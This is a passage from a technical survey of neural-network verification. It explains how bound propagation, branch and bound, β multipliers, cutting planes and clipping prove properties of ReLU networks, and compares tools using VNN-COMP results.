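| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

Swisa and Katz report time savings of 5.88 to 56.20 percent. Both figures come from the robustness queries, where the policy saved 5.88 percent against Polarity and 56.20 percent against Pseudo-Impact, the weakest rule on these networks. Compared with the best fixed rule, the policy saved about 6 percent on robustness and 10 percent on safety. Swisa and Katz also claim in the abstract that the policy substantially reduces solver iterations, but it needed more iterations than Polarity in both tests and more than BaBSR on the safety properties.

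The training and test data may also not have been fully separate. Swisa and Katz say they trained on about 5 percent of the queries and tested on the rest, but the robustness results cover 99 percent of the 3,000 queries.

Each policy took about two hours to train. Recovering that time takes about 350 robustness queries, at a saving of 20.5 seconds per query over Polarity, so the method suits someone with many queries to run on the same network. Nobody has yet shown that the gain carries over to another network. Both policies were tested on the same family of small networks that supplied their training data, and Swisa and Katz leave transfer to other input sizes and architectures for future work.

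## Branch and bound on graphics processors

The best verifiers in the comparisons of 2018 and 2020 solved at least one linear program for every subproblem, and on the larger convolutional network each program took more than five seconds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, argue that this held verifiers back because the programs are slow to solve and their solvers cannot make good use of a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of identical arithmetic operations at once. Linear bound propagation consists of matrix multiplications much like those in training, which GPUs do very fast, so Xu and colleagues used it in place of the linear program inside branch and bound.

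### Thousands of parts in one pass

All parts of a problem share the network's weights. They differ only in the phases that the splits have fixed and in the pre-activation bounds, which determine the lines for each ReLU. A verifier can therefore stack the coefficients of many parts into one array and carry them back through the layers together. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can now process tens of thousands of parts at once.

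In each round, the verifier removes n parts from the list instead of one, chooses a unit to split in each, bounds the 2n new parts in one pass, and discards those whose bounds are positive. This changes the search order as well as the bounding method, because the verifier no longer works only on the worst part. The new order adds no work if the property is true, but if it is false, the verifier may bound many parts that a one-at-a-time search would never reach.

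Replacing the linear program caused two problems. The first was looser bounds, which Xu and colleagues tightened by optimising the slopes, as in α-CROWN. They also optimised the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds, so the final bounds can be tighter than those from a linear program, whose triangle relaxations stay fixed while the solver runs.

The second problem was that the verifier was no longer complete. In the running example, y = relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 1) − relu(x) on the interval from −4 to 4, the splits can make units 1 and 2 active and unit 3 inactive. The output formula is then −x + 2(x − 1) = x − 2. No input produces these phases, as the example of clause learning showed. A linear program detects the contradiction, but bound propagation minimises x − 2 over the whole interval and returns −6, and there is no unit left to split.

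Xu and colleagues point out that some earlier work had assumed completeness without justifying it. Their own verifier still solves linear programs to check whether a part is empty, but only when necessary. On one GPU, it was about 30 times faster than basic branch and bound with linear programs, and up to 3 times faster than the best complete verifiers of the time.

### Adding the split constraints to the bound

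Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for the linear program. Suppose the backward pass has reached a hidden layer and the output is at least a·z + c, where z is the vector of that layer's pre-activations. In the current part, a split has made unit j inactive, so z_j ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the product βz_j is zero or negative throughout the part, so

output ≥ a·z + c ≥ a·z + βz_j + c.

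If the split makes unit j active, then z_j ≥ 0 and the verifier subtracts βz_j instead. In both cases, only one coefficient changes, and the backward pass continues as before. Every split unit gets its own β.

Adding this term can raise the bound, even though the term is never positive inside the part, because the verifier takes the minimum over the whole box. The box also includes inputs outside the part, where z_j is positive and the term raises the expression.

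In the running example, split on unit 3 and take the part where x ≤ 0. Unit 1 is active there and unit 2 is inactive, so the output is −x. Its minimum over the whole interval is −4, at x = 4, which is outside the part. Adding βx gives (β − 1)x, whose minimum over the interval is −4·|β − 1|:

| β | Expression | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x | −4 |
| 1/2 | −x/2 | −2 |
| 3/4 | −x/4 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
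| 2 | x | −4 |

The true minimum on this part is 0, so every row gives a valid bound, and β = 1 gives the exact minimum. A poor choice of β loosens the bound but never makes it invalid. Any β between 1/2 and 3/2 gives a bound above −2, which is enough to prove y > −2, so the verifier can stop at β = 3/4 without finding the best value.

In the other part, x ≥ 0 and unit 3 outputs x. Units 1 and 2 are relaxed with lower slopes α₁ and α₂, which gives

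y ≥ (2α₂ − α₁ − 1 − β)x − 2α₂.

The best choice is α₂ = 1/2 with α₁ = β = 0, which gives a bound of −1, so optimizing the slope alone is enough to reach it.

In a network with many inputs, the result at the input layer is a linear function whose coefficients depend on β. Let v be the vector of these coefficients and k the constant. On a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, the minimum is

v·x₀ + k − ε·(|v₁| + … + |v_d|).

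With the slopes fixed, the bound is a concave function of all the β values, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. The verifier takes a few gradient steps and resets any negative β to zero. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps. They proved that, when the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with the split constraints.

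With one input, the verifier could shorten the interval, but with several, a split usually gives a constraint that no box can express. Let p and q both lie between −1 and 1, and suppose a split requires p − q ≥ 0. Each input can still take any value from −1 to 1, so the box stays the same. The minimum of 2p − q over this box is −3. Subtracting β(p − q) with β = 1 leaves p, whose minimum over the box is −1, and this is the true minimum of 2p − q under the constraint.

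The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect empty parts. In the contradictory part above, it subtracts β₂(x − 1) for unit 2 and adds β₃x for unit 3. If both multipliers equal t, the two terms add up to t, and the bound becomes −6 + t. The bound exceeds −2 once t is above 4, so the verifier discards the part. The bound can pass any value because t can grow without limit, and an unbounded dual means that the original linear program has no solution. A short optimisation may stop before the bound is high enough to discard the part, but the bound is still valid, so the verifier only does extra work. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is complete if the verifier runs the optimisation to convergence once it has split every unit.

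### Many weak bounds instead of a few strong ones

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three networks that classify small colour images from CIFAR-10, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. The table gives the average time and, in brackets, the share of properties that reached the limit. Most of the competing results come from other publications, so the hardware differs.

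| Bounding method and splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, BaBSR | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition, FSB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

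Lagrangian decomposition, which also runs on a GPU, solves each layer separately by formula and uses multipliers to make the solutions for neighbouring layers agree. Wang and colleagues say it typically needs hundreds of iterations to come close to the linear program's bound.

The verifiers in the first and fourth rows use the same splitting rule. On the Base network, the one that solves linear programs examined about 1,000 subproblems per property, or one every 2.3 seconds. β-CROWN examined about 510,000, or more than 2,000 per second, and finished in a tenth of the time. In 2018, BaBSB had beaten Planet by examining far fewer subproblems with much tighter bounds, but here the faster verifier, running on a GPU, was the one that examined more subproblems.

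Part of the increase comes from looser bounds. Wang and colleagues computed the intermediate bounds once at the start and afterwards updated only those of the split units, because they found recomputing every bound in every part too slow. This is close to the "old bounds kept" column in the earlier table of first splits, where the order of the splits mattered most.

A few unsolved properties dominate the averages. If each one counts as an hour, the three on the Base network account for 108 of the 118 seconds in the last row, and the 97 solved properties took about 10.5 seconds each. On one core of an ordinary processor, the same verifier averaged 249 seconds with four properties unsolved, or about 110 seconds per solved property. The GPU was therefore roughly ten times faster on the properties that each run solved. Even the single core was much faster than the linear programs, partly because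 of a better splitting rule.

When Wang and colleagues left out either set of parameters, the slopes or the multipliers, the average time on the Base network rose from 118 to about 163 seconds.

A verifier can also stop branch and bound early and report the lowest bound over the remaining parts. Wang and colleagues did this on a digit classifier trained on attacked images. The triangle relaxation with the best available intermediate bounds proved 14 percent of the test images robust. PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes groups of units jointly, proved 44.5 percent, and β-CROWN with branching proved 70.5 percent in 21 seconds per image. At most 76.5 percent could be robust, because attacks succeeded on the rest. On this network, splitting the region proved more images robust than using a tighter relaxation of the whole region. Each part is still subject to the convex relaxation barrier, but splitting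 reduces the relaxation error.

### Cutting planes from an integer solver

Some properties still took too long to verify. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a general mixed-integer solver could settle some of these fairly quickly, sometimes without branching, and attributes this to cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is a linear inequality that every exact solution of the mixed-integer program satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. Adding it tightens the relaxation without excluding anything the network can do.

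The running example has a cut that makes branching unnecessary:

h₃ ≤ h₂ + 1.

For x ≤ 1, the real h₃ is at most 1. For x ≥ 1, h₂ = x − 1 and h₃ = x, so the two sides are equal. The relaxed solution at x = 1 has h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 2.5, which violates the cut. With the cut in place,

y = h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ ≥ h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≥ −1,

which is the exact minimum.

This cut involves two units in one layer, as the joint constraints in k-ReLU do. Zhang and colleagues allow more general cuts, which require a weighted sum of pre-activations, unit outputs and the variables δ from the big-M encoding to be at most a constant d. The terms can come from any layers. Their method, GCP-CROWN, treats such a cut as β-CROWN treats a split. It multiplies the weighted sum minus d by some β ≥ 0 and adds the product to the bound, which remains valid for any such β. In the example, β = 1 adds h₃ − h₂ − 1, which cancels the −h₃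 in the output.

The triangle relaxation eliminates the variables δ, but many of the strongest known cuts contain them. Zhang and colleagues therefore return to the relaxed big-M encoding and derive the backward pass from its dual. The resulting rule is still a formula for each unit, so a GPU can apply it without a linear-program solver.

The cuts come from a commercial mixed-integer solver running on the CPU. Zhang and colleagues turn off its branching and use the solver only to produce cuts, while the GPU does the branching. Of the three choices, GCP-CROWN changes the bounding method and keeps the same splitting rule and search order.

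GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every property in oval20, the benchmark built on the Base, Wide and Deep networks, with an average time below five seconds. β-CROWN had left five of the 300 properties unsolved, and those five accounted for about 60 seconds of its 67-second average, so most of the improvement comes from a few hard properties. On the harder benchmark oval21, GCP-CROWN verified twice as many properties as the winner of the 2021 competition.

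### Cuts from finished parts

An integer solver takes longer to generate cuts for a larger network, and may not produce any before the time limit. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain cuts from the search itself. Whenever their method, BICCOS, proves the property on a part, it records the combination of phases that defined the part and excludes that combination everywhere else. If the part had units 1 and 3 inactive, the cut is

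δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1,

so at least one of the two units must be active. In general, the sum of δ over the part's active units, minus the sum over its inactive units, must be at most the number of active units minus one.

This is clause learning written as a linear inequality. A solver like NeuralSAT can use a clause only after settling all but one of the units involved, but the inequality can tighten the relaxation earlier, while the δ variables are still fractional.

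Unlike the cuts from the integer solver, these cuts exclude real inputs of the network. They remove no counterexamples, because the verifier has already proved the property in the parts that contain the excluded inputs. But the bound with these cuts applies only to the remaining inputs, and it may be higher than the network's true minimum.

A cut from a long path through the tree is weak because it excludes only one combination of unit states. Suppose the verifier splits the running example on unit 1 first and keeps its old bounds. Neither part has a bound above −2. The verifier then takes the part where unit 1 is inactive, splits it on unit 3, and proves the property for the case where unit 3 is also inactive. The resulting cut, δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1, adds no constraint to the part where unit 1 is active, because δ₁ is already 1 there. But the verifier can prove the property from unit 3 being inactive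 alone, so it can drop unit 1 from the cut. The stronger cut, δ₃ ≥ 1, makes unit 3 active in the part where unit 1 is active. The constraints there now require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, so y is at least 0 and the verifier discards that part without splitting it.

BICCOS looks for such shorter cuts by scoring how much each split contributed to the proof. It also grows many shallow trees before the main search, only to collect cuts. BICCOS changes both the search order, through these trees, and the bounding method, through the cuts.

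Zhou and colleagues also had to extend GCP-CROWN's formula, which could give wrong results when a cut contained a δ that a split had already fixed. Editing the cuts separately for each part would be slow, so they added multipliers for the fixed variables, which lets the whole batch use the same list of cuts. Without cuts, the extended formula reduces to β-CROWN's.

The BICCOS paper reports that the method finds hundreds of useful cuts during a run and verifies more properties than earlier tools on a wide range of benchmarks. These include large networks for the image collections CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, for which cuts from an integer solver were impractical.

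### Reusing discarded constraints

Keeping the initial intermediate bounds saves time, but it leaves the triangles deep in the tree larger than they need to be. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tightens these bounds with information that a verifier has already computed and would otherwise discard.

When the linear lower bound from the backward pass fails to prove the property on a part, the verifier normally discards the bound and splits the part. But the bound still restricts where a counterexample can be. A counterexample has an output of zero or less, so the bound must also be zero or less there. Every split gives a similar constraint, because the verifier has linear bounds on the split unit's pre-activation.

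In the running example, a counterexample would have y ≤ −2. With both lower slopes set to 0, the earlier section obtained

y ≥ −x/2 − 2,

whose minimum is −4. That bound proves nothing, but any x with y ≤ −2 must satisfy −x/2 − 2 ≤ −2, which means x ≥ 0. The verifier can therefore halve the interval without a split. From 0 to 4, unit 1 is inactive and unit 3 is active, and a slope of 1/2 for unit 2 gives y ≥ −1, so the property holds. The optimised slopes would have been no use for this step. They gave the better bound of −2.5, but the line was constant and excluded no inputs at all.

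Relaxed clipping applies this idea to one input coordinate at a time. It sets every other coordinate to the end of its range that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy, solves for the remaining one, and moves the side of the box if the result is tighter. The formula takes time proportional to the number of inputs. The smaller box tightens the bounds of all units at once.

A constraint such as p ≥ q leaves the range of each input unchanged, so shrinking the box doesn't help. For such cases, complete clipping minimises a chosen unit's linear bound subject to the constraint. A single constraint has a single multiplier, β, so the problem reduces to maximising a concave function of β. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report that their exact method is about 880 times faster than Gurobi. They need that speed because a mid-sized vision transformer, a type of image network, would require about 152,000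 such problems for every part.

Both forms of clipping change the bounding method, and a verifier can combine them with either input cuts or phase splits. Their largest reported effect is 96 percent fewer subproblems, on a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers. The savings in time are smaller and less consistent. On three benchmarks with input cuts, relaxed clipping was always faster than no clipping. Complete clipping was the fastest on one, taking 84 seconds against 115 without clipping. On another, it took 2,846 seconds against 1,581, because tightening each part took more time than having fewer parts saved.

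Complete clipping helped most on difficult control problems:

| Problem | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | time-out | 209,504 s | 78,818 s |
| The same, larger region | time-out | time-out | 104,614 s |

The last proof took about 29 hours. Extra work on each part is worthwhile when the tree would otherwise be very large, as with lookahead branching.

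### Exact treatment of a few units

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, argue that more branching is the wrong use of time on hard properties. The number of parts a verifier can process grows in proportion to the time limit, but the number it must process can double with each additional unit that matters. If it does double each time, 200 times as much time covers only seven or eight more units.

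They support this by running α,β-CROWN with different time limits on networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 images. The third column shows the share of images on which attacks failed, which is the most any verifier could prove robust. The fourth and fifth columns show the share that α,β-CROWN proved robust.

| Network | ReLU units | Upper limit | 10 s limit | 2,000 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
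| Digits, 5×100 | 500 | 90% | 33% | 40% |
| Digits, 8×100 | 800 | 86% | 23% | 28% |
| Digits, 6×500 | 3,000 | 94% | 41% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 62% | 34% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With the extra time, the verifier settled between 3 and 8 percent more images on the first four networks. Size alone does not explain the difficulty. Half of the images remain undecided for the network with 500 units, but none do for the largest network, because its training made it easy to verify. The largest network classifies only 29 percent of the images correctly.

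Partial MILP (mixed-integer linear program) works through the network layer by layer and solves a small mixed-integer program for each pre-activation bound. In each program, δ must be 0 or 1 for only a few units and can take any value between 0 and 1 for the rest, so the solving time is exponential only in the number of units whose δ must be 0 or 1. The tighter bounds then shrink the triangles in later layers.

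How much the bound improves depends on which units are treated exactly. Liao and colleagues first adapted the scores of BaBSR and FSB, but these do not account for a unit's phase in the solution that produces the bound. They compute their own score from the solution of one linear program. In the running example, this solution is x = 1, where units 1 and 2 correctly output 0 but unit 3 outputs 2.5 instead of 1. Treating units 1 and 2 exactly would leave the bound at −2.5, because the same solution would still satisfy every constraint, whereas treating unit 3 exactly raises the bound to −1. BaBSR nonetheless gave unit 2 a score of 1.25.

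Liao and colleagues prove that their score never underestimates the improvement from treating a unit exactly, so a verifier can safely relax a unit with a low score. Choosing units by this score gives the same accuracy as an earlier rule based on outgoing weights, with about one-sixth as many exact units.

The study's complete tool, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit, then applies partial MILP to the images still undecided. On the six hard networks in the study, α,β-CROWN left 20 to 58 percent of images undecided even with 2,000 seconds per image. Hybrid MILP left 8 to 15 percent undecided and took an average of 46 to about 420 seconds per image.

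The results on these networks suggest that tightening intermediate bounds is a better use of time than running the same search for longer. They do not show that branching itself is the problem, because mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound. Partial MILP moves some of the branching from the output to the units inside the network and changes the bounding method. Its score acts as a splitting rule inside the small programs. Hybrid MILP also relies on ordinary branch and bound for the easy images.

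The comparison leaves out some strong competitors. Liao and colleagues did not test GCP-CROWN because they lacked the commercial solver it requires, though they state that it is only slightly more accurate on these networks. They also left out a variant of α,β-CROWN that uses mixed-integer programs to tighten intermediate bounds before branching. In 2021, Wang and colleagues used this variant to prove 69.9 percent of images on a 5×100 digit network, where attacks showed that at most 84.2 percent could be proved. On four small digit networks, it left between 13 and 20 percent of images undecided, taking under two minutes per image. The test images differ, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for Hybrid MILP, but this variant, a similar method, had already narrowed much of the gap that Hybrid MILP closes on small networks.

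Liao and colleagues reply that the older variant doesn't scale beyond about 2,000 ReLU units, because it treats every unit in its integer programs exactly. Two of their six hard networks have more units than that, including CNN-B-Adv, which has more than two million parameters. Those two networks provide the best evidence for treating only a few units exactly. All the tests concern robustness around single images, and Liao and colleagues expect similar difficulties with properties that cover wider regions.

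## How large a network can be verified, and what sets the limit

The tests in the previous sections used different machines, time limits and properties, so they give no common measure of how large a network a verifier can handle. The best available measure comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Its organisers run every tool themselves on the same problems, using rented machines of equal cost.

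### The competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 16 benchmarks in a regular track and nine in an extended track. Eight teams entered the competition, and one withdrew during the evaluation. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and its time limits may total at most six hours. Teams chose from three machines, two with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processor cores but no GPU. They had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

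A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so every benchmark counts equally.

The 2026 edition, held in Lisbon in July, was larger, with 13 tools from 11 teams, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives the regular-track scores and leaves out four of the six new tools.

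| Tool | 2025, out of 1,600 | 2026, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |

In both years, the winner combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, uses many of the same techniques. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

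SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline tool, runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits the problem. On the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, 27 percent as many. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and solved nothing on some benchmarks. Still, the difference between the two percentages suggests that splitting the problem matters far more for proving properties than for finding counterexamples.

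### Parameters predict little

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances in 2026, or 94 percent, and all 245 extended ones. This average hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence filters | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
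| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA, image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, image classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| TLLVerifyBench, lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
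| VGGNet16, image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count and the number of ReLU units are both poor guides to whether a network can be verified. The largest network, VGGNet16, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGGNet16 properties and left more than a third of the transformer properties undecided. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units and a CORA network has 1,750. The TinyImageNet classifier has 17 convolutional layers, yet it had a higher share of solved instances than CORA.

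Small networks can also be difficult to verify. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all the LSNC-ReLU instances, and the next best tool solved 11 percent of them. These instances concern Lyapunov stability, meaning that a controller brings an aircraft back to its resting state from anywhere in a region, so the verifier has to cover a wide set of states instead of a small box around one input.

The number of parameters mainly determines the time and memory that one bounding pass needs. The number of passes depends on how many parts the verifier must create, which depends on how loose its bounds are compared with the margin. Some VGGNet16 properties, for example, change only a single pixel, so most of the input is constant. VGGNet16 instances were also allowed an average of 20 minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for a CORA instance.

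### Unstable units

Only unstable units add relaxation error and need splits, so a large network with few of them can be easier to verify than a small one with many.

The benchmark Relusplitter, by Li and Nguyen of George Mason University, tests this directly. It turns stable units into unstable ones without changing the function that the network computes. For example, suppose a unit's pre-activation z always lies between 1 and 5, so the unit outputs z. The expression

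3 + relu(z − 3) − relu(3 − z)

gives the same output using two unstable units. At z = 3 its true value is 3, but the triangle relaxation allows anything from 2 to 4. The running example has the same flaw, since two of its three units together compute the straight line −x.

Such rewriting should not affect attacks, which only need the network's outputs. In 2026, seven tools found all 24 counterexamples in this benchmark. The number of proofs varied much more:

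| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck | 24 | 96 |
| NeuralSAT | 24 | 84 |
| PyRAT | 24 | 70 |
| Bright | 24 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 24 | 28 |
| n2v | 24 | 9 |

These totals combine the original networks with the rewritten ones, which also had a time limit three times as long, so we cannot tell from them how much harder the extra unstable units make verification. They do show that the best verifiers can handle this amount of rewriting.

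### Depth

Bounds become looser from layer to layer, most rapidly in interval arithmetic. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Suppose a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic correctly places both outputs between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2x₁, which also stays between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. If ten layers apply this same pair of formulas without ReLUs, the true outputs stay between −32 and 32, while interval arithmetic gives −1,024 to 1,024.

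Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measured the effect on digit classifiers with layers of 256 units. They divided each network's matrices between two GPUs. Exact intermediate bounds would have required extra communication, so they used interval arithmetic for the ReLU units inside the divided blocks and compared the resulting output bounds with those from ordinary CROWN.

| Network | Largest change in a lower bound |
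|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.00000006 |
| 4 layers | 5.64 |
| 6 layers | 792 |

The two-layer network had no ReLU inside a divided block, so its bounds hardly changed. In the six-layer network, the bounds were still sound but far too loose to be useful.

CROWN loses less because it tracks what the units have in common, but the error from each relaxed unit still loosens the bounds of later layers. More units in those layers then become unstable. In tests by Liao and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved fewer images robust on a digit network with eight layers of 100 units than on one with five, although attacks failed on similar shares of the images for both networks.

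### Inputs and radius

A verifier can cut the input region into small boxes when a network has only a few inputs, however many parameters it has. The lattice networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and five tools solved all 32 instances. One of them, SobolBox, samples inputs and then searches near the most extreme outputs, so its claims of proof are unsound. With two inputs, though, the samples were dense enough for every answer to be right.

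For image networks, the radius matters as much as the number of inputs. Consider a unit in the first layer with weights wᵢ whose pre-activation is z₀ at the centre of the box. It becomes unstable when

ε·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) > |z₀|.

A larger radius therefore makes more units unstable and enlarges the triangles of units that were already unstable. Adding inputs has a similar effect if the weights stay the same size, because the sum has more terms.

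A tiny input region makes a large network much easier to verify, as in the MetaRoom benchmark. Its networks recognise objects in rooms from 5,376 input values and have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the regions cover camera movements of as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances, and 93 of the answers were proofs.

A benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers is at the other extreme, with radii from 1 to 15. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any. Besides the large radii, these networks are also difficult to verify because they contain sign functions, which jump from −1 to 1, so an arbitrarily small change in a pre-activation can cause a large change in the output.

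### Small margins

A verifier can discard a piece only when the error in its bound is smaller than the margin on that piece. In the running example, whose minimum is −1, a verifier using interval arithmetic and repeated halving needs six pieces to prove that the output stays above −2, nine to prove that it stays above −1.1, and twelve for −1.01. The number grows slowly because only the pieces next to x = 1 need further cuts.

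The number of boxes can grow much faster with more inputs. Suppose the same network receives x = p − q, where p and q are separate inputs. The minimum occurs at every point of the line p − q = 1, so the verifier needs small boxes along the whole line, and their number grows in proportion to 1/margin. With d inputs, the minimum can occur on a surface of d − 1 dimensions, and the number of boxes can grow like (1/margin)^(d−1).

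For the transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN developers removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded and every image that a simple CROWN-like pass could prove robust. This favours images with small worst-case margins, probably small enough that errors in the bounds matter. The selection explains part of the verifier's low success rate on the transformers. The rest may come from the attention layers, which are not piecewise linear.

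### Memory

A verifier runs fastest when its data fit on one GPU, and a single layer can be too large for that. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 hidden units, whose first weight matrix takes about 4 gigabytes. Bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs with CROWN used up to 26.8 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes on the GPU that most teams chose in VNN-COMP 2026. CROWN must store the coefficients of its backward pass as well as the weights.

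Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared two ways of using a second GPU. Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficients between the GPUs. It lowered peak memory to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU, but in deeper networks it also caused the loose bounds described above. Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights and assembles each layer's full matrix just before using it. The arithmetic is the same as on one GPU, so the bounds are identical to the last bit, but peak memory on wide networks fell by only 34 to 39 percent. They used fully sharded data parallelism to complete a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks from the competition.

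During branching, however, they found that α-CROWN's optimised slopes, not the weights, were the memory bottleneck, because all parts share the weights while each part can have its own slopes. In a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the weight matrix between the layers has a million entries, or 4 megabytes. If the verifier processes 1,000 parts at once, storing one slope per unit for each part already adds two million numbers. If it also optimises separate slopes for the lower and upper bound of every unit in the second layer, it needs 2 × 1,000 × 1,000 slopes per part, or 8 gigabytes for all 1,000 parts.

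Dividing the weights between GPUs therefore doesn't remove the main limit on branching. A verifier can process fewer parts at a time, which makes it slower, or share slopes between bounds, which makes the bounds looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name slope storage as the main direction for future work.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Whoever trains a network can make it easier to verify. Interval-bound training uses interval arithmetic to bound each label's score over the ε-box around each training image. It then computes the usual training loss with the correct label's score at its lower bound and every other label's score at its upper bound. If the correct label still has the highest score, interval arithmetic alone proves the network robust around that image.

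This loss can differ between networks that compute the same function. Interval-bound training favours the rewritten form of the running example over the original because interval arithmetic gives it a tighter lower bound, whereas ordinary training favours neither. It also discourages any function that needs large weights that cancel one another, even if that function is more accurate.

Training can also reduce the number of unstable units directly, the reverse of what Relusplitter does, by adding a penalty for each unit whose pre-activation bounds have opposite signs. The drawback is that the network becomes closer to linear around each training image, because a unit with a fixed phase is linear throughout the region.

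Recent image classifiers show how much accuracy networks lose when they are trained partly on interval bounds. Kaulen trained six such classifiers for a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The table's last column adds the timeouts to the images proved robust, giving the highest share that could be robust.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts | Upper limit |
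|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

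Training the standard CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by 26 percentage points. It also makes the network easier to verify, apparently because the stricter training target produces tighter bounds. The share of timeouts falls from 6.58 to 1.34 percent, even though the region is larger.

At radius 2/255, the results don't show which network is more robust. The verifier proved fewer images robust for the wide network, but the upper limit on how many could be robust is higher because so many runs timed out. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for this kind of training. Better training is of little practical use if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

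His benchmark contains 60 instances from these networks, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and refuted 11. SuperSimple also refuted 11 but proved none, so the harder proofs required branching even on networks trained for verifiability.

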